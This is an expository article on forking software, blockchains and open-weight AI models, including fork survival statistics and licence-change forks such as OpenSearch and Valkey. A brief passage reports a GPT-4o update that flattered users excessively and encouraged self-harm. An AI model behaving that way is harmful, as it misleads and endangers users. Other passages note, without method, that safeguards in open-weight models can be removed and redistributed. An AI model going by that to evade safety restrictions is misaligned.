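# Forking open-weight AI models: a check on developers' power and a way around safety restrictions

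## What counts as a fork in software, blockchains and AI models

A fork is an independent line of development that starts from a copy of an existing project. The original project, or whoever runs it, is called the fork's upstream. Programmers borrowed the word "fork" from fork(), the call that a program on a Unix-like system uses to copy itself, after which both copies run independently. The office suite LibreOffice began as a fork of OpenOffice.org, and the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Cash began as a split in Bitcoin's ledger. More recently, people have started forking AI models, because many companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make the models work.

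Anyone who can fork a project can reject its owner's next decision and carry on with a working copy. That decision might be about a licence or a menu in an office suite, or about which requests an AI model refuses. Forking an AI model can therefore affect both how much power AI companies have over their users and whether the companies' safety restrictions hold.

### Weights, derivatives and safeguards

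A language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with the user's text. To produce an answer, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends up with a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. It picks one and repeats the process. Developers set the weights through training, in which their computers work through an enormous quantity of text and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors. But the result is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can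 copy them for almost nothing.

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source model to come with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most models that people call open source don't meet this standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-weight" for them instead, because their developers withhold the datasets and the training pipeline. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with code for running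 them but not for training them, and had a restrictive licence.

The Initiative's test is simpler for ordinary programs. The developer must supply the source code because that is the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, when the Initiative began its work on AI, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for making changes to an AI system would be. Weights are about as unreadable as a compiled program, and nobody can correct them line by line, but more training changes them quite effectively.

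That extra training of an existing model is called fine-tuning. It usually uses a smaller, more specific dataset and costs a small fraction as much as the original training. A clinic might fine-tune a general model to draft medical notes. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists several related techniques. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates only a small part of the model, and people often share the result as an adapter, a small file that works only with the original weights. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for example by averaging them. In distillation, a smaller model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one.

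Many copies involve no new training. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version can fit on an ordinary laptop, but it is somewhat less accurate. Hugging Face, the main registry from which people download models, encourages developers in its *Hub documentation* to upload such versions for users with limited computing power. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family relations among the 1.86 million models on the site. One of its examples, IBM's granite-3.1, had eighteen direct descendants, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were compressed copies.

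All eighteen are derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of the registry, counts a model as derived if it takes over another model's weights and then adds training, quantization or merging. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. By this rule, a distilled model that starts from fresh weights is not a derivative of the model it imitates, however similar their behavior.

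When someone copies a model, what happens to its safeguards depends on whether they are part of the weights. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. External safeguards include filters on questions and answers, monitoring for misuse, and bans on abusive accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model themselves can easily switch off the external safeguards. The built-in ones are copied with the weights, though further training can undo them.

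The developer also loses the means to correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work.

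### Four criteria for a fork

Derivation is a matter of ancestry. Whether something is a fork depends also on what people do with the copy, and for that the most useful definition comes from software research. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, wanted to find every significant fork in the history of free software, so they had to decide what to count. In their account a fork occurs when part of a development community, or an outside party, starts a completely independent line of development from a project's source code. It should have:

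1. a new project name;
2. a branch of the software, meaning a copy of the code on which separate work proceeds;
3. parallel infrastructure, such as its own website, version control system and mailing lists;
4. a new developer community, disjoint from the original one.

They began with 235 candidates and excluded 15. They excluded the network tool Wireshark because it was Ethereal under a new name, which the same community had adopted after a trademark problem. They also excluded the multimedia program Gereqi, which Wikipedia listed as a fork of Amarok, because its author had written it in a different programming language and used none of Amarok's code.

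Forks differ from branches, mods and derivations. A branch on its own is a parallel copy of the code within one project, where developers can work on new features without disturbing the stable version. A mod is an enhancement that runs only if the user has the original, as with many additions to computer games. An adapter for an AI model is much like a mod in this respect. Robles and González-Barahona also exclude what they call derivations, new systems whose makers keep them compatible with the old one, as the makers of Linux distributions generally do.

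The largest source of confusion is GitHub, the dominant site for hosting open-source code. GitHub's *Forks* defines a fork as a repository (a project's store of code and history) that starts as a copy of another and stays connected to it. Most people who press the fork button want to propose a change to the original project, and some only want a bookmark. DeVault (2019) recalls in *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning* that before GitHub, programmers would have called such a copy a personal branch. DeVault runs a competing service and blames GitHub's commercial interests for the change, but researchers without that stake describe the same shift. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) call the contributor's copy a social fork and reserve "hard fork" for a copy whose makers develop it separately from the original. They identified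 15,306 hard forks on GitHub, a tiny minority of the at least 5.7 million forks there at the time (more than 114,000 projects had over 50 forks each).

In interviews with 18 developers, Zhou and colleagues learned that many hard forks had grown slowly out of social forks, without anyone planning a break. A substantial number of hard forks also still exchanged code with upstream occasionally, so a fork can be independent without being isolated. Its independence seems to depend on who decides what goes into the next version.

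Comparing files cannot settle the question either. In *Forking Without Clicking*, Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020) proposed recognising forks by shared history, treating two repositories as related if they contain the same recorded change or, at some point, the same complete set of files. This catches copies made without GitHub's fork button, a common practice among Linux kernel developers. The researchers deliberately ignored whether the people behind the copies are rivals or collaborators. Inherited weights similarly show where an AI model came from, but not whether anyone is developing it in a new direction.

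In blockchains, forking can also mean splitting the ledger. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a central bookkeeper, by running software with the same rules about which entries are valid. Coin Center's *Hard Fork*, a primer for policymakers by a cryptocurrency policy group, distinguishes splitting the ledger from copying the software. The founders of Litecoin and Dogecoin copied Bitcoin's code and started new ledgers from scratch. Bitcoin Cash resulted from a chain split, in which two groups adopt incompatible rules and then keep separate ledgers with a shared past. Someone with ten bitcoins before the split had ten coins on each ledger afterwards, and could spend coins on one without affecting those on the other.

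"Hard fork" has a different meaning in blockchains. The glossary entry *hard fork* from NIST, the US standards agency, applies the term to any change in blockchain software that is not backwards compatible, so that computers on the old version can no longer transact with updated ones. If everyone updates, there is still only one ledger and nobody has left. A lasting chain split, however, meets the four criteria fairly well if the ledger takes the place of the code.

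### What a fork takes along

A fork copies only part of what made the original project work. Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, compared seven software forks, from the one that turned Mambo into Joomla in 2005 to the one that produced Valkey from the database Redis in 2024. All seven kept the code, but none obtained the name, the trademark or the main domain. They differed in the update channel, the server that an installed program checks for new versions. ClassicPress began in 2018 as a version of the website software WordPress without its new editor, but it still checks WordPress.org for plugin updates.

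| | Software fork | Chain split | Fork of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the copy contains** | Full source code | The ledger up to the split, with everyone's balances, and the software that runs it | A finished snapshot of the weights, usually with code to run them |
| **History** | Every recorded change, if the project uses Git | Every transaction before the split | Usually no record of training beyond what the developer has published |
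| **Means to rebuild the original** | Present in the source code | Present in the software and ledger | Missing: training data, training pipeline and computing power |
| **Infrastructure and people** | New bug tracker and mailing lists; must win over developers | Needs computers to maintain its ledger; developers and holders choose a side | Needs hosting, hardware and people who can train models |
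| **Name and domain** | Stay with upstream | One side keeps the old name, the other needs a new one | Upstream keeps its own; makers of derivatives often put the base model's name inside theirs |
| **Update channel** | Own server, or continued reliance on upstream | Each user installs the software of one side or both | None that reaches downloaded copies; users must fetch new weights |
| **Safeguards** | Those in the code come along | The rules in the software come along until the new group changes them | Built-in ones come along; upstream's filters and monitoring do not |

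Software forks inherit so much because Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, gives every copy the project's complete history, though Robles and González-Barahona note that bug trackers and mailing lists are much harder to copy. A chain split also duplicates what users own. If users leave their coins with an exchange, the exchange controls the access keys and so decides whether those users receive the coins on the new ledger.

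People who fork a model get an expensive finished product but few of the means of producing it. They can modify the weights, but they cannot repeat the original training with one decision changed, whereas programmers who have a program's source code can rewrite any part of it. To keep up with the next generation of models, they need their own data and hardware, or they have to wait for a developer to publish new weights. On Hugging Face, an uploader can mark a model as superseded, which puts a notice on the old model's page but doesn't change the files on people's own machines. The developer therefore cannot repair a flaw in those copies, and users who dislike a repair can keep the old version.

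### Four derivatives, two forks

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, compresses it to fit a laptop and keeps it there. The copy meets the second criterion at most. It has no name, infrastructure or developers of its own, so it is a derivative and not a fork. The owner still benefits, because the copy will keep working even if the developer withdraws the model or changes the terms for later versions.

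A company's fine-tuned product is harder to classify. In March 2026 the maker of the coding tool Cursor confirmed that its new model, Composer 2, was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at the launch and that users had found references to it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computation on further training as Moonshot had on the base, which is a lot to call fine-tuning. Composer has its own name, servers and developers, and Cursor controls its development, so it counts as a fork.

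However, the next version, Composer 2.5, started again from Kimi K2.5's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company that always returns to the upstream developer's weights, and someday needs newer ones, is less independent than its product's name suggests. Cursor also offers Composer 2.5 only through its own product, so its customers can't leave with a working copy of the model, as Cursor could when leaving Moonshot.

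A public derivative with its own maintainers is the clearest fork among the four. A group that adapted a model to a language its developer neglected, published the result under a new name, answered bug reports and released improved versions would meet all four criteria. Early examples are easy to find in the registry. Hugging Face illustrates its version notices with mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v3, whose page points to a successor, v4. Successive versions like these are evidence that someone is directing the model's development, although a single uploader does not yet amount to a community.

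The last case is a modified model whose built-in safeguards someone has deliberately removed. The person uploads it once, under a new name, and never returns. It has a name and altered weights, but nobody continues to develop it, so it does not count as a fork. This hardly matters to someone who wants output that the original model's safeguards blocked, because the file will work the same way years later. Its users also need no skill in training models. Tse and colleagues stress that a capable team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run directly.

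The label matters in practice because counting every derivative as a fork would make the thirteen compressed copies of IBM's model look like thirteen departures from IBM, when their makers may be content with it. Counting only true forks would leave out the abandoned upload, which can do as much damage as a well-maintained project.

### Check and leak

The ability to fork acts as a check when it limits what a developer can impose on users. A developer may drop an unpopular plan because people could otherwise leave with a copy, even if nobody ever does. In the handbook Producing OSS, Karl Fogel tells project leaders that a fork hurts a project by drawing away developers and users, not merely by existing. The fourth criterion matters so much here because users have little reason to move to a copy that no one maintains, so such a copy puts little pressure on the original developer.

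A leak is the loss of a safety restriction when someone makes or uses a fork. For AI models, the term must also cover lesser derivatives, because a modified model that was uploaded and then abandoned can lack restrictions as completely as a fork. A leak therefore seems to require less than a check on developers' power. It may take only one person who can alter the weights and has somewhere to put them, whereas a check depends on a credible alternative that people would use, probably for years.

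Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models have benefits, including the decentralisation of power, because people can use and adapt them without central control, and that their risks are hard to manage for the same reason. Forking can therefore affect both developers' power and safety, but one effect can occur without the other. People might remove the safeguards from copies that nobody maintains, which would put no pressure on the original developer. A developer might also face serious rivals whose makers keep every safeguard in place. Can the freedom to copy and change a model both limit developers' power and let people get around safety restrictions, and under what conditions does each happen?

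## How many software forks survive

A fork gives unhappy users an alternative only if its developers keep maintaining it. Programmers were forking software long before anyone released a language model, so there are enough old forks to see how many survived. Among forks well known enough to appear in Wikipedia, 73% survived. Among GitHub forks whose makers developed them separately, about 56% survived, by a looser standard. If every copy on GitHub counts as an attempt, the figure is about one in 5,400.

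### Forks that made it into Wikipedia

Researchers usually sort forks by four outcomes proposed by the long-standing open-source advocate David A. Wheeler: the fork stops, the original stops, the two merge again, or both continue, typically by specialising in different things. Wheeler expected most forks to stop, because anyone can declare a fork but keeping one going takes considerable effort. Robles and González-Barahona tested this on their collection of 220 forks and added a fifth outcome, in which both projects stop.

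Robles and González-Barahona found the forks by searching the English Wikipedia for "software fork" in August 2011 and going through the 1,500 results by hand. For each fork, they looked up the date, the reason and the latest sign of work, such as a new release, on both the original project and the fork. They classed a project as discontinued if it had shown no activity since mid-2010. They processed five to eight forks an hour, so some of their judgements were probably rough, but they put their research log online for others to check.

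Technical reasons were the most common, accounting for 60 forks. Typically, some developers wanted a feature that the project's leaders wouldn't accept. Another 44 forks continued a project whose developers had stopped work or seemed about to. In 29 cases, people wanted a project that was more responsive to its community. Legal matters such as licences and trademarks led to 24 forks, a company's commercial strategy to 20, and disputes within the team to 16. Five forks were experiments, and the researchers found no reason for the other 22.

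These categories overlap. The developers of the chat program Pidgin once replaced a text box that users could resize with one that resized itself. Many users objected, but the developers refused to change it back. *Oh Yeah?*, a post on Jeff Atwood's blog Coding Horror, describes the fork that followed, Funpidgin, whose makers promised users the final say over features. Robles and González-Barahona classified the fork as technical but noted that the dispute was not only technical. Forks over community control and team disputes, the clearest revolts against a project's leaders, make up about a fifth of the total (45 of 220). The true share of such revolts is probably higher, since some technical forks were also about who makes decisions.

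The researchers tabulated outcomes for 218 of the forks. Both projects were still going in 95 cases. Only the original had stopped in 65, only the fork in 30, and both in 19. Seven pairs had merged again, and two had some other outcome. So the fork survived in 160 cases, or 73%.

Wheeler's guess looks badly wrong on these numbers, but 44 of the 65 originals that stopped were already dead or in danger when the fork began. Excluding those cases, most forks still survived (116 of 174, or 67%), but more forks than originals stopped (30 compared with 21).

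### Hard forks on GitHub

Zhou and colleagues wanted a sample that didn't depend on fame. By June 2019 GitHub listed 47 million forks, far too many to read through, so they wrote a program to pick out the hard forks. It first collected every fork with at least one of these features:

- the words "fork of" in its description;
- at least three proposed changes from people other than its owner;
- at least 100 recorded changes of its own;
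- at least a year between its first and last change;
- a clearly different name from the original's.

This gave 63,314 candidates. The program discarded coursework, document collections, forks with no changes of their own, and forks with fewer than three stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. It also discarded a fork if the original had absorbed 30% or more of its changes, if its owner was a major contributor to the original, or if the project had apparently just moved to a new account. That left 15,306 hard forks.

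The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be probable mistakes. They could not say how many hard forks the program had missed. They knew of only three suitable test cases, and it found all three.

Hadian, Ghari and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Trends and Practices of Forks in Open-Source Software Repositories*, object that Zhou and colleagues never properly justified the 30% cut-off. Hadian's team tried other cut-offs on 2,567 forks of Java projects. They counted 919 hard forks when a fork needed only one change merged into the original to be classed as social, and 1,634 when it needed every change merged. Any survival rate for hard forks therefore depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose.

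Zhou and colleagues sorted the forks they studied by comparing when developers worked on each fork and on its original. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones.

| Outcome | Wikipedia forks (Robles and González-Barahona) | GitHub hard forks (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fork continued a dead or dying project and lasted** | 44 (20%) | 632 (4%) |
| **Fork tried to continue one and failed** | 0 | 420 (3%) |
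| **Fork of an active project, both still going** | 95 (44%) | 723 (5%) |
| **Fork outlasted an active original** | 21 (10%) | 7,280 (48%) |
| **Fork did not outlast the original** | 30 (14%) | 6,251 (41%) |
| **Both stopped** | 19 (9%) | Not separate |
| **Merged again** | 7 (3%) | Not separate |
| **Other** | 2 (1%) | None |
| **Total** | 218 | 15,306 |

On GitHub, 47.6% of the hard forks outlasted an original that was active when they began. Another 8.9% either ran alongside an active original or revived a dead one. Altogether, 8,635 forks, or 56%, lasted in one of these ways, while 43.6% did not last.

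This sense of success is weaker than the Wikipedia study's. A fork that outlasted its original may have stopped since, and a revival counted as a success if it stayed active for more than six months. Small projects also often stop on their own, so a fork can outlast one without being especially strong. This may be why both the original and the fork survived much more often in the Wikipedia sample, where many of the originals were famous programs with large followings.

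Two errors in the 2020 paper could mislead anyone who compares the studies. Zhou and colleagues report 1,157 cases in which the fork and the original both stayed active, but the categories they list for this outcome add up to 1,355. In 576 of those cases, the fork revived a project whose original remained inactive, so both projects were active in only 779 cases, about 5%. They also swap two results from the 2012 study, whose table shows that the original stopped in 29.8% of cases and the fork in 13.8%.

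### What counts as an attempt

The 8,635 forks that lasted are 0.02% of the 47 million forks on GitHub, but hardly any of the other forks' owners had tried to start an independent project. Hadian and colleagues traced the families of 1,038 Java projects, each with at least one hard fork, and found 367,353 repositories. Of these, 289,501 were unchanged copies, and most of the changed ones had only one contributor.

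A more recent count gives a similarly tiny share. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular projects and looked for those with at least ten stars, 100 changes of their own and some new work in the past year. They found 3,820, spread over 977 of the projects. They give the share as 0.08%, though their counts work out to 0.07% of all the forks, or 0.13% of the 2.9 million left after they removed non-software projects. These figures can't give a survival rate because the study counted only the serious forks alive in 2025, not those that had stopped.

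| Starting group | Forks in the group | Forks that lasted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forks in Wikipedia, 2011** | 218 | 160 | 73% |
| **The same, without continuations of dying projects** | 174 | 116 | 67% |
| **Hard forks on GitHub, 2019** | 15,306 | 8,635 | 56% |
| **All forks on GitHub, 2019** | 47 million | 8,635 | 0.02% |
| **All forks of 2,000 popular projects, 2025** | 5.8 million | 3,820 active | 0.07% |

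Attempts to revive dead projects show the same problem on a smaller scale. All 44 attempts in the Wikipedia sample succeeded, compared with 632 of 1,052 (60%) on GitHub. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) instead started with failed projects and examined the most popular fork of each. Most of these forks had attracted little interest, and the paper concludes that people rarely use forks to continue failed projects. These results are compatible because failed revivals seldom become famous, and projects that nobody tries to revive never appear in a sample of revivals.

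Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source licences to more restrictive ones since 2018. Five of them, including the search engine Elasticsearch, gave rise to a lasting hard fork. So even when a company withdraws freedoms that its users relied on, a lasting fork seems to follow less than a third of the time.

Despite their faults, the Wikipedia figures are probably the best guide to whether a large group of developers could leave a well-known project and keep going. The GitHub study is a better guide to what happens when a few people develop a small project separately. The figures for all copies mainly show that people can copy a project by pressing a button, without committing to develop it.

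### Fame, filters and unfinished histories

The Wikipedia sample almost certainly makes forks look more durable than they are. The Apache web server began as a continuation of an abandoned program, NCSA HTTPd, and has a Wikipedia page because it succeeded. Someone who tried the same thing and gave up after a month would be unlikely to get a mention, and Atwood suspected that most forks "die in vast, nameless numbers". Robles and González-Barahona checked the first 300 Google results for forks they had missed and found none, but search results also favour famous projects. They argued that forking keeps software going, because the original and the fork had both stopped in only 19 cases. However, software that two groups had abandoned may have been too obscure for their sample.

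Zhou and colleagues did not select forks for their fame, but several of their filters favored forks that lasted. Of their 15,306 hard forks, 11,268 had at least a year of separate development. A fork that its owner dropped after two months could qualify only in another way, such as by taking a new name, and still needed three stars. The researchers needed these rules to separate hard forks from social ones, but the rules probably excluded many of the earliest failures from the sample behind the 56% figure.

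They also missed forks made without GitHub's fork button. Pietri and colleagues estimated that between 1.6 million and 6.8 million repositories on GitHub share history with another repository without carrying GitHub's fork label. Forks on other sites are missing too. *Deforking the World of Code* (2026) maps related projects by the recorded changes they share, and researchers could use this map to follow forks from one site to another. No one knows whether the missing forks last longer or shorter than the rest.

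Both studies also measure survival only up to a particular date. Robles and González-Barahona found only 13 forks from before 1998 and around 20 a year from 2003 onwards, so most of their forks were less than nine years old when they checked. Some of the survivors have presumably become inactive since then. Projects that seem dead can also resume, as 56 originals on GitHub did after someone forked them.

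The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a standard statistical method for handling unfinished histories. It calculates the share of projects still under observation that kept going in each period, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose there are 100 forks, and 20 stop in their first year. Of the 80 left, 40 are too young to have had a second year, and 10 of the other 40 stop during theirs. By a simple count, 70 of the 100 are still active, but the estimator gives a two-year survival rate of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

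*Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) applied this and related methods to projects in general and found that those with large teams, frequent changes and major releases were more likely to survive in the long run. There seems to be no survival estimate of this kind for hard forks. Zhou and colleagues published their dataset, so someone could attempt one, but it would still leave out the forks that their filters removed.

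### What survival proves

Some forks that count as failures changed the original project. When Linux developers split off their own version of glibc, a basic library that other programs rely on, glibc's maintainers improved it to win users back. The fork's users returned to a better library, and the fork ended. The seven mergers in the Wikipedia sample don't count as survivals either, though one was close to a total victory for the fork. The GNU project adopted EGCS, a fork of its GCC compiler, as its official compiler and abandoned the old code. More recently, io.js rejoined Node.js after the two sides settled their dispute.

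Other forks last for years without putting pressure on anyone. Many of the fork owners whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed did not see themselves as competing with the original. One described a fork as a light version for a different group of users. Another had made over 1,500 changes that the original lacked, but still relied on the original's developers for improvements. Some owners of original projects welcomed forks that served people they didn't want to serve themselves, such as beginners. These relationships were friendly and gave the original's leaders little reason to change course. The interviews may overstate how common this is, since only 18 of the 242 people invited took part, mostly owners of forks that were still active.

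The number of people who use a fork is probably a better measure of its influence than its age. *An Empirical Investigation of Forks as Variants in npm*, by Businge, Decan and colleagues, examined 12,813 forks published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Most had fewer releases and fewer dependent packages than the originals. There were exceptions, however. For example, 2,046 other packages depended on a fork called selenium-server, compared with 97 that depended on the original.

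A popular fork may still have no one maintaining it. Zhu and colleagues describe tokio-tar, the most widely used fork of a library for unpacking archive files. Its maintainers had stopped work without clearly announcing it, and many programs still depended on it when a serious security flaw became known in 2025. No fix was coming, so users had to switch to another fork. Even active projects can miss fixes. In 83 of 153 security-related cases that the researchers checked by hand, a project had apparently not applied a fix that already existed in a related one.

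Survival rates also leave out every dispute in which a project's leaders backed down before anyone made a fork. *Governance without rules*, an article on the management of open-source projects, argues that the possibility of a fork matters more than actual forks, which are uncommon and undesirable.

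## How the threat of a fork restrains those who run a project

Someone who runs an open-source project cannot stop its users from taking the code elsewhere. In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of the handbook *Producing OSS*, Karl Fogel uses this fact to explain much of how such projects work. He compares a project's leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the whole country at any time and move to the copy. Such a ruler would have to treat people better than one whose subjects could not leave. Fogel concludes that open-source projects have no true dictators, even though some leaders are called "benevolent dictator". A leader who starts making bad decisions will usually compromise before anyone leaves.

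Other programmers have made the same argument. The intertwingly blog post *Forcing Leaders Into Benevolence* (2005) quotes Jason Hunter, who thought companies would be far more responsive if any competitor could take their source code.

The argument is hard to test, because a successful threat leaves no fork behind to count. It helps to split it into the claims it depends on:

1. Users can copy the project.
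2. Enough of them would move to the copy.
3. Someone can maintain the copy.
4. The leader knows this.
5. The leader would rather concede than lose the people who would go.

### Exit and voice

In Exit, Voice, and Loyalty (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for people who are unhappy with a company, an organisation or a state: they can leave ("exit") or stay and press for improvements ("voice"). Parents who dislike a public school can move their child to a private one or campaign for a better school. Loyalty makes some people stay and complain even though they could leave.

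*Open Source Communities and Forks* (Viseur and Charleux, 2021) treats the fork as a new form of exit, one that open-source licences permit. Unlike a customer who leaves a shop with nothing, people who fork a program take it with them. If the program is large, they have to leave together, since no single user could maintain it. A serious fork therefore usually begins with a lot of discussion, which the project's leader can follow.

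Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* reviews a model by William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder of when the possibility of exit makes a government give way. In the model, a government tries to take something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government backs down only if it values keeping the citizen more than what it wants to take, and the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss. In that case the citizen doesn't even need to complain. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad.

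This is close to Fogel's argument, but it makes the fifth claim more demanding by requiring that a leader need the particular people who might leave.

Schoppa thinks the model leaves out the hardest part of politics, getting people to act together. People with no way out have a strong reason to organise, whereas an easy exit draws off those who would have complained the loudest. Hirschman suspected that school officials might even enjoy the quiet after the most demanding parents had left. Schoppa therefore expects leaders to respond when leaving is easy or impossible, but less so in between. Large software projects often seem to fall in between, since the licence allows people to leave but maintaining a fork takes a lot of work.

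### What a fork has to be worth

The following condition is this reference's own illustration. It ignores a lot, but it shows how much a leader can get away with. A fork pays when

N × g > S + U + L

Here N is the number of firms that move, and g is the yearly burden each escapes. S is the start-up cost, spread over the years the fork is likely to last. U is the yearly upkeep, and L is the yearly value of the upstream improvements the firms give up.

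Suppose 1,000 firms depend on a program and the three costs of forking it total $5 million a year. If the leader imposes a fee or restriction that costs each firm $4,000 a year, the firms lose $4 million in total. Forking would cost more, so they stay. The threat of a fork limits what the leader can impose, but the leader can still cost each firm up to $5,000 a year before forking becomes cheaper. If each firm must also spend the equivalent of $2,000 a year on switching, the limit rises to $7,000.

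All this assumes that the firms act as one. They usually don't, and the limit then rises quickly:

| What the firms do | Yearly burden per firm before a fork pays |
|---|---|
| **All 1,000 move and share the cost** | $5,000 |
| **All would share the cost, but they give the fork only a 50% chance of working** | $10,000 |
| **Only 200 are willing to move** | $25,000 |
| **All would use the fork, but only 50 would pay for it** | $100,000 for each of the 50 |

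The last row is probably the most realistic. Anyone can use an open-source fork, including firms that contributed nothing, so every firm would like the others to pay. But a single firm that stands to lose more than $5 million a year can fund the fork itself, even if the other 999 contribute nothing.

People can coordinate resistance more easily when a change is sudden. Schoppa describes work by Luis Medina on a dictator who wonders whether it is safe to multiply water fees by five. Such an increase hurts everyone at once, and people become more willing to act because they expect others to act too. A licence change announced on a single day has a similar effect, so a project leader who tightens the terms a little every year may face less resistance for the same total burden.

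A few well-placed people can also decide which version of a project everyone else uses. EGCS, the fork that replaced the original GCC compiler, succeeded partly because several operating-system distributors made it their default, so their users got it without choosing it. As Fogel tells it, GCC's maintainers then saw that they would lose their users even if they kept the name.

### Three licence changes

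The best evidence on this comes from disputes between small software companies and large cloud providers. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) describes the usual pattern. A company (the "vendor") owns an open-source program and employs most of its developers. Cloud providers such as Amazon's AWS sell the program as an online service. The vendor then releases new versions under a licence that restricts such use. It can do this alone because outside contributors have often signed agreements that give it the necessary rights.

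A lasting fork followed in three cases: Elasticsearch, a search engine; Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure; and Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. Foster collected the recorded changes to all three programs and their forks from GitHub and worked out who employed each regular contributor. Foster identified many employers from profiles and company email addresses, and found the rest by checking LinkedIn or asking people in the projects.

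| | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence change** | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| **Who started the fork** | Amazon | Companies that used Terraform | Redis contributors, backed by their employers |
| **Vendor's regular staff contributors, year before** | 67 people, 96% of added lines | 21 people, 93% of added lines | 6 people, 80% of added lines but 28% of changes |
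| **Regular outside contributors, before and after** | 3, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 12, then 0 |
| **Contributors to the fork** | 9 regulars in the first year, 7 of them from Amazon | 31 people at 11 organisations in the first year | 29 people at 10 companies in the first six months |
| **Fork's contributors who had worked on the original** | 9, mostly occasional | None | 18 |

"Regular" means at least ten changes in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for Terraform and Redis. The follow-up period for Redis was only six months. For OpenTofu and Valkey, Foster counted everyone at organisations whose people had together made at least five changes.

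The mix of contributors to Elasticsearch and Terraform barely changed after their new licences, because their vendors, Elastic and HashiCorp, had written nearly all the code before and continued to do so. At Redis, by contrast, outsiders from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson had made 54% of the changes in the year before the new licence. (Redis's own staff had added more lines, but a few very large changes inflated that figure.) In the six months afterwards, no outsider made five or more changes. Most of the regular outside contributors moved to Valkey. By the end of its first year, according to Foster and Germonprez, Valkey had more than 50 contributors from over a dozen companies, including more than 20 who had previously worked on Redis.

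OpenTofu's survival is more surprising than OpenSearch's. Successful forks used to be led by people who already knew the code, as with LibreOffice, but none of OpenTofu's contributors had contributed to Terraform. Amazon had an easier start with OpenSearch. Nine of its contributors had worked on Elasticsearch, including five Amazon employees and one person who had come from Elastic. Willison notes in *Elasticsearch is open source again* that AWS had also sponsored its own packaged version of Elasticsearch since 2019.

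So the third claim, that someone can maintain the copy, is true in all three cases, but only because companies paid for the work. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the lines added to OpenSearch in its first year. Spacelift's employees made the most changes to OpenTofu and wrote 55% of its added lines, and env0 and Scalr wrote another quarter. Amazon had 13 people working on Valkey, more than any other company. Google wrote 41% of Valkey's added lines, but most of those came from two formatting changes.

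These companies acted to protect their own businesses. When AWS announced its fork, it offered 18 versions of Elasticsearch as a paid service. It told customers that the service would run on the new code and that it would keep adding features and fixes. AWS therefore met the condition above on its own, since its burden was large enough to justify the whole cost of the fork.

The claim that users can copy the project also held, because a vendor cannot withdraw the open licence from versions it has already released. *Why Open Source Forking Is a Hot-Button Issue* (Brock, 2024) recounts that HashiCorp accused OpenTofu of using code it had no right to, and that public records showed the code came from before the licence change. Users who begin with software under one of the restrictive licences have less protection. Riehle, who studies commercial open source, warns that if the vendor stops offering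 the software for free, they will be left with an ageing version and a licence that makes it hard to build a community around a fork.

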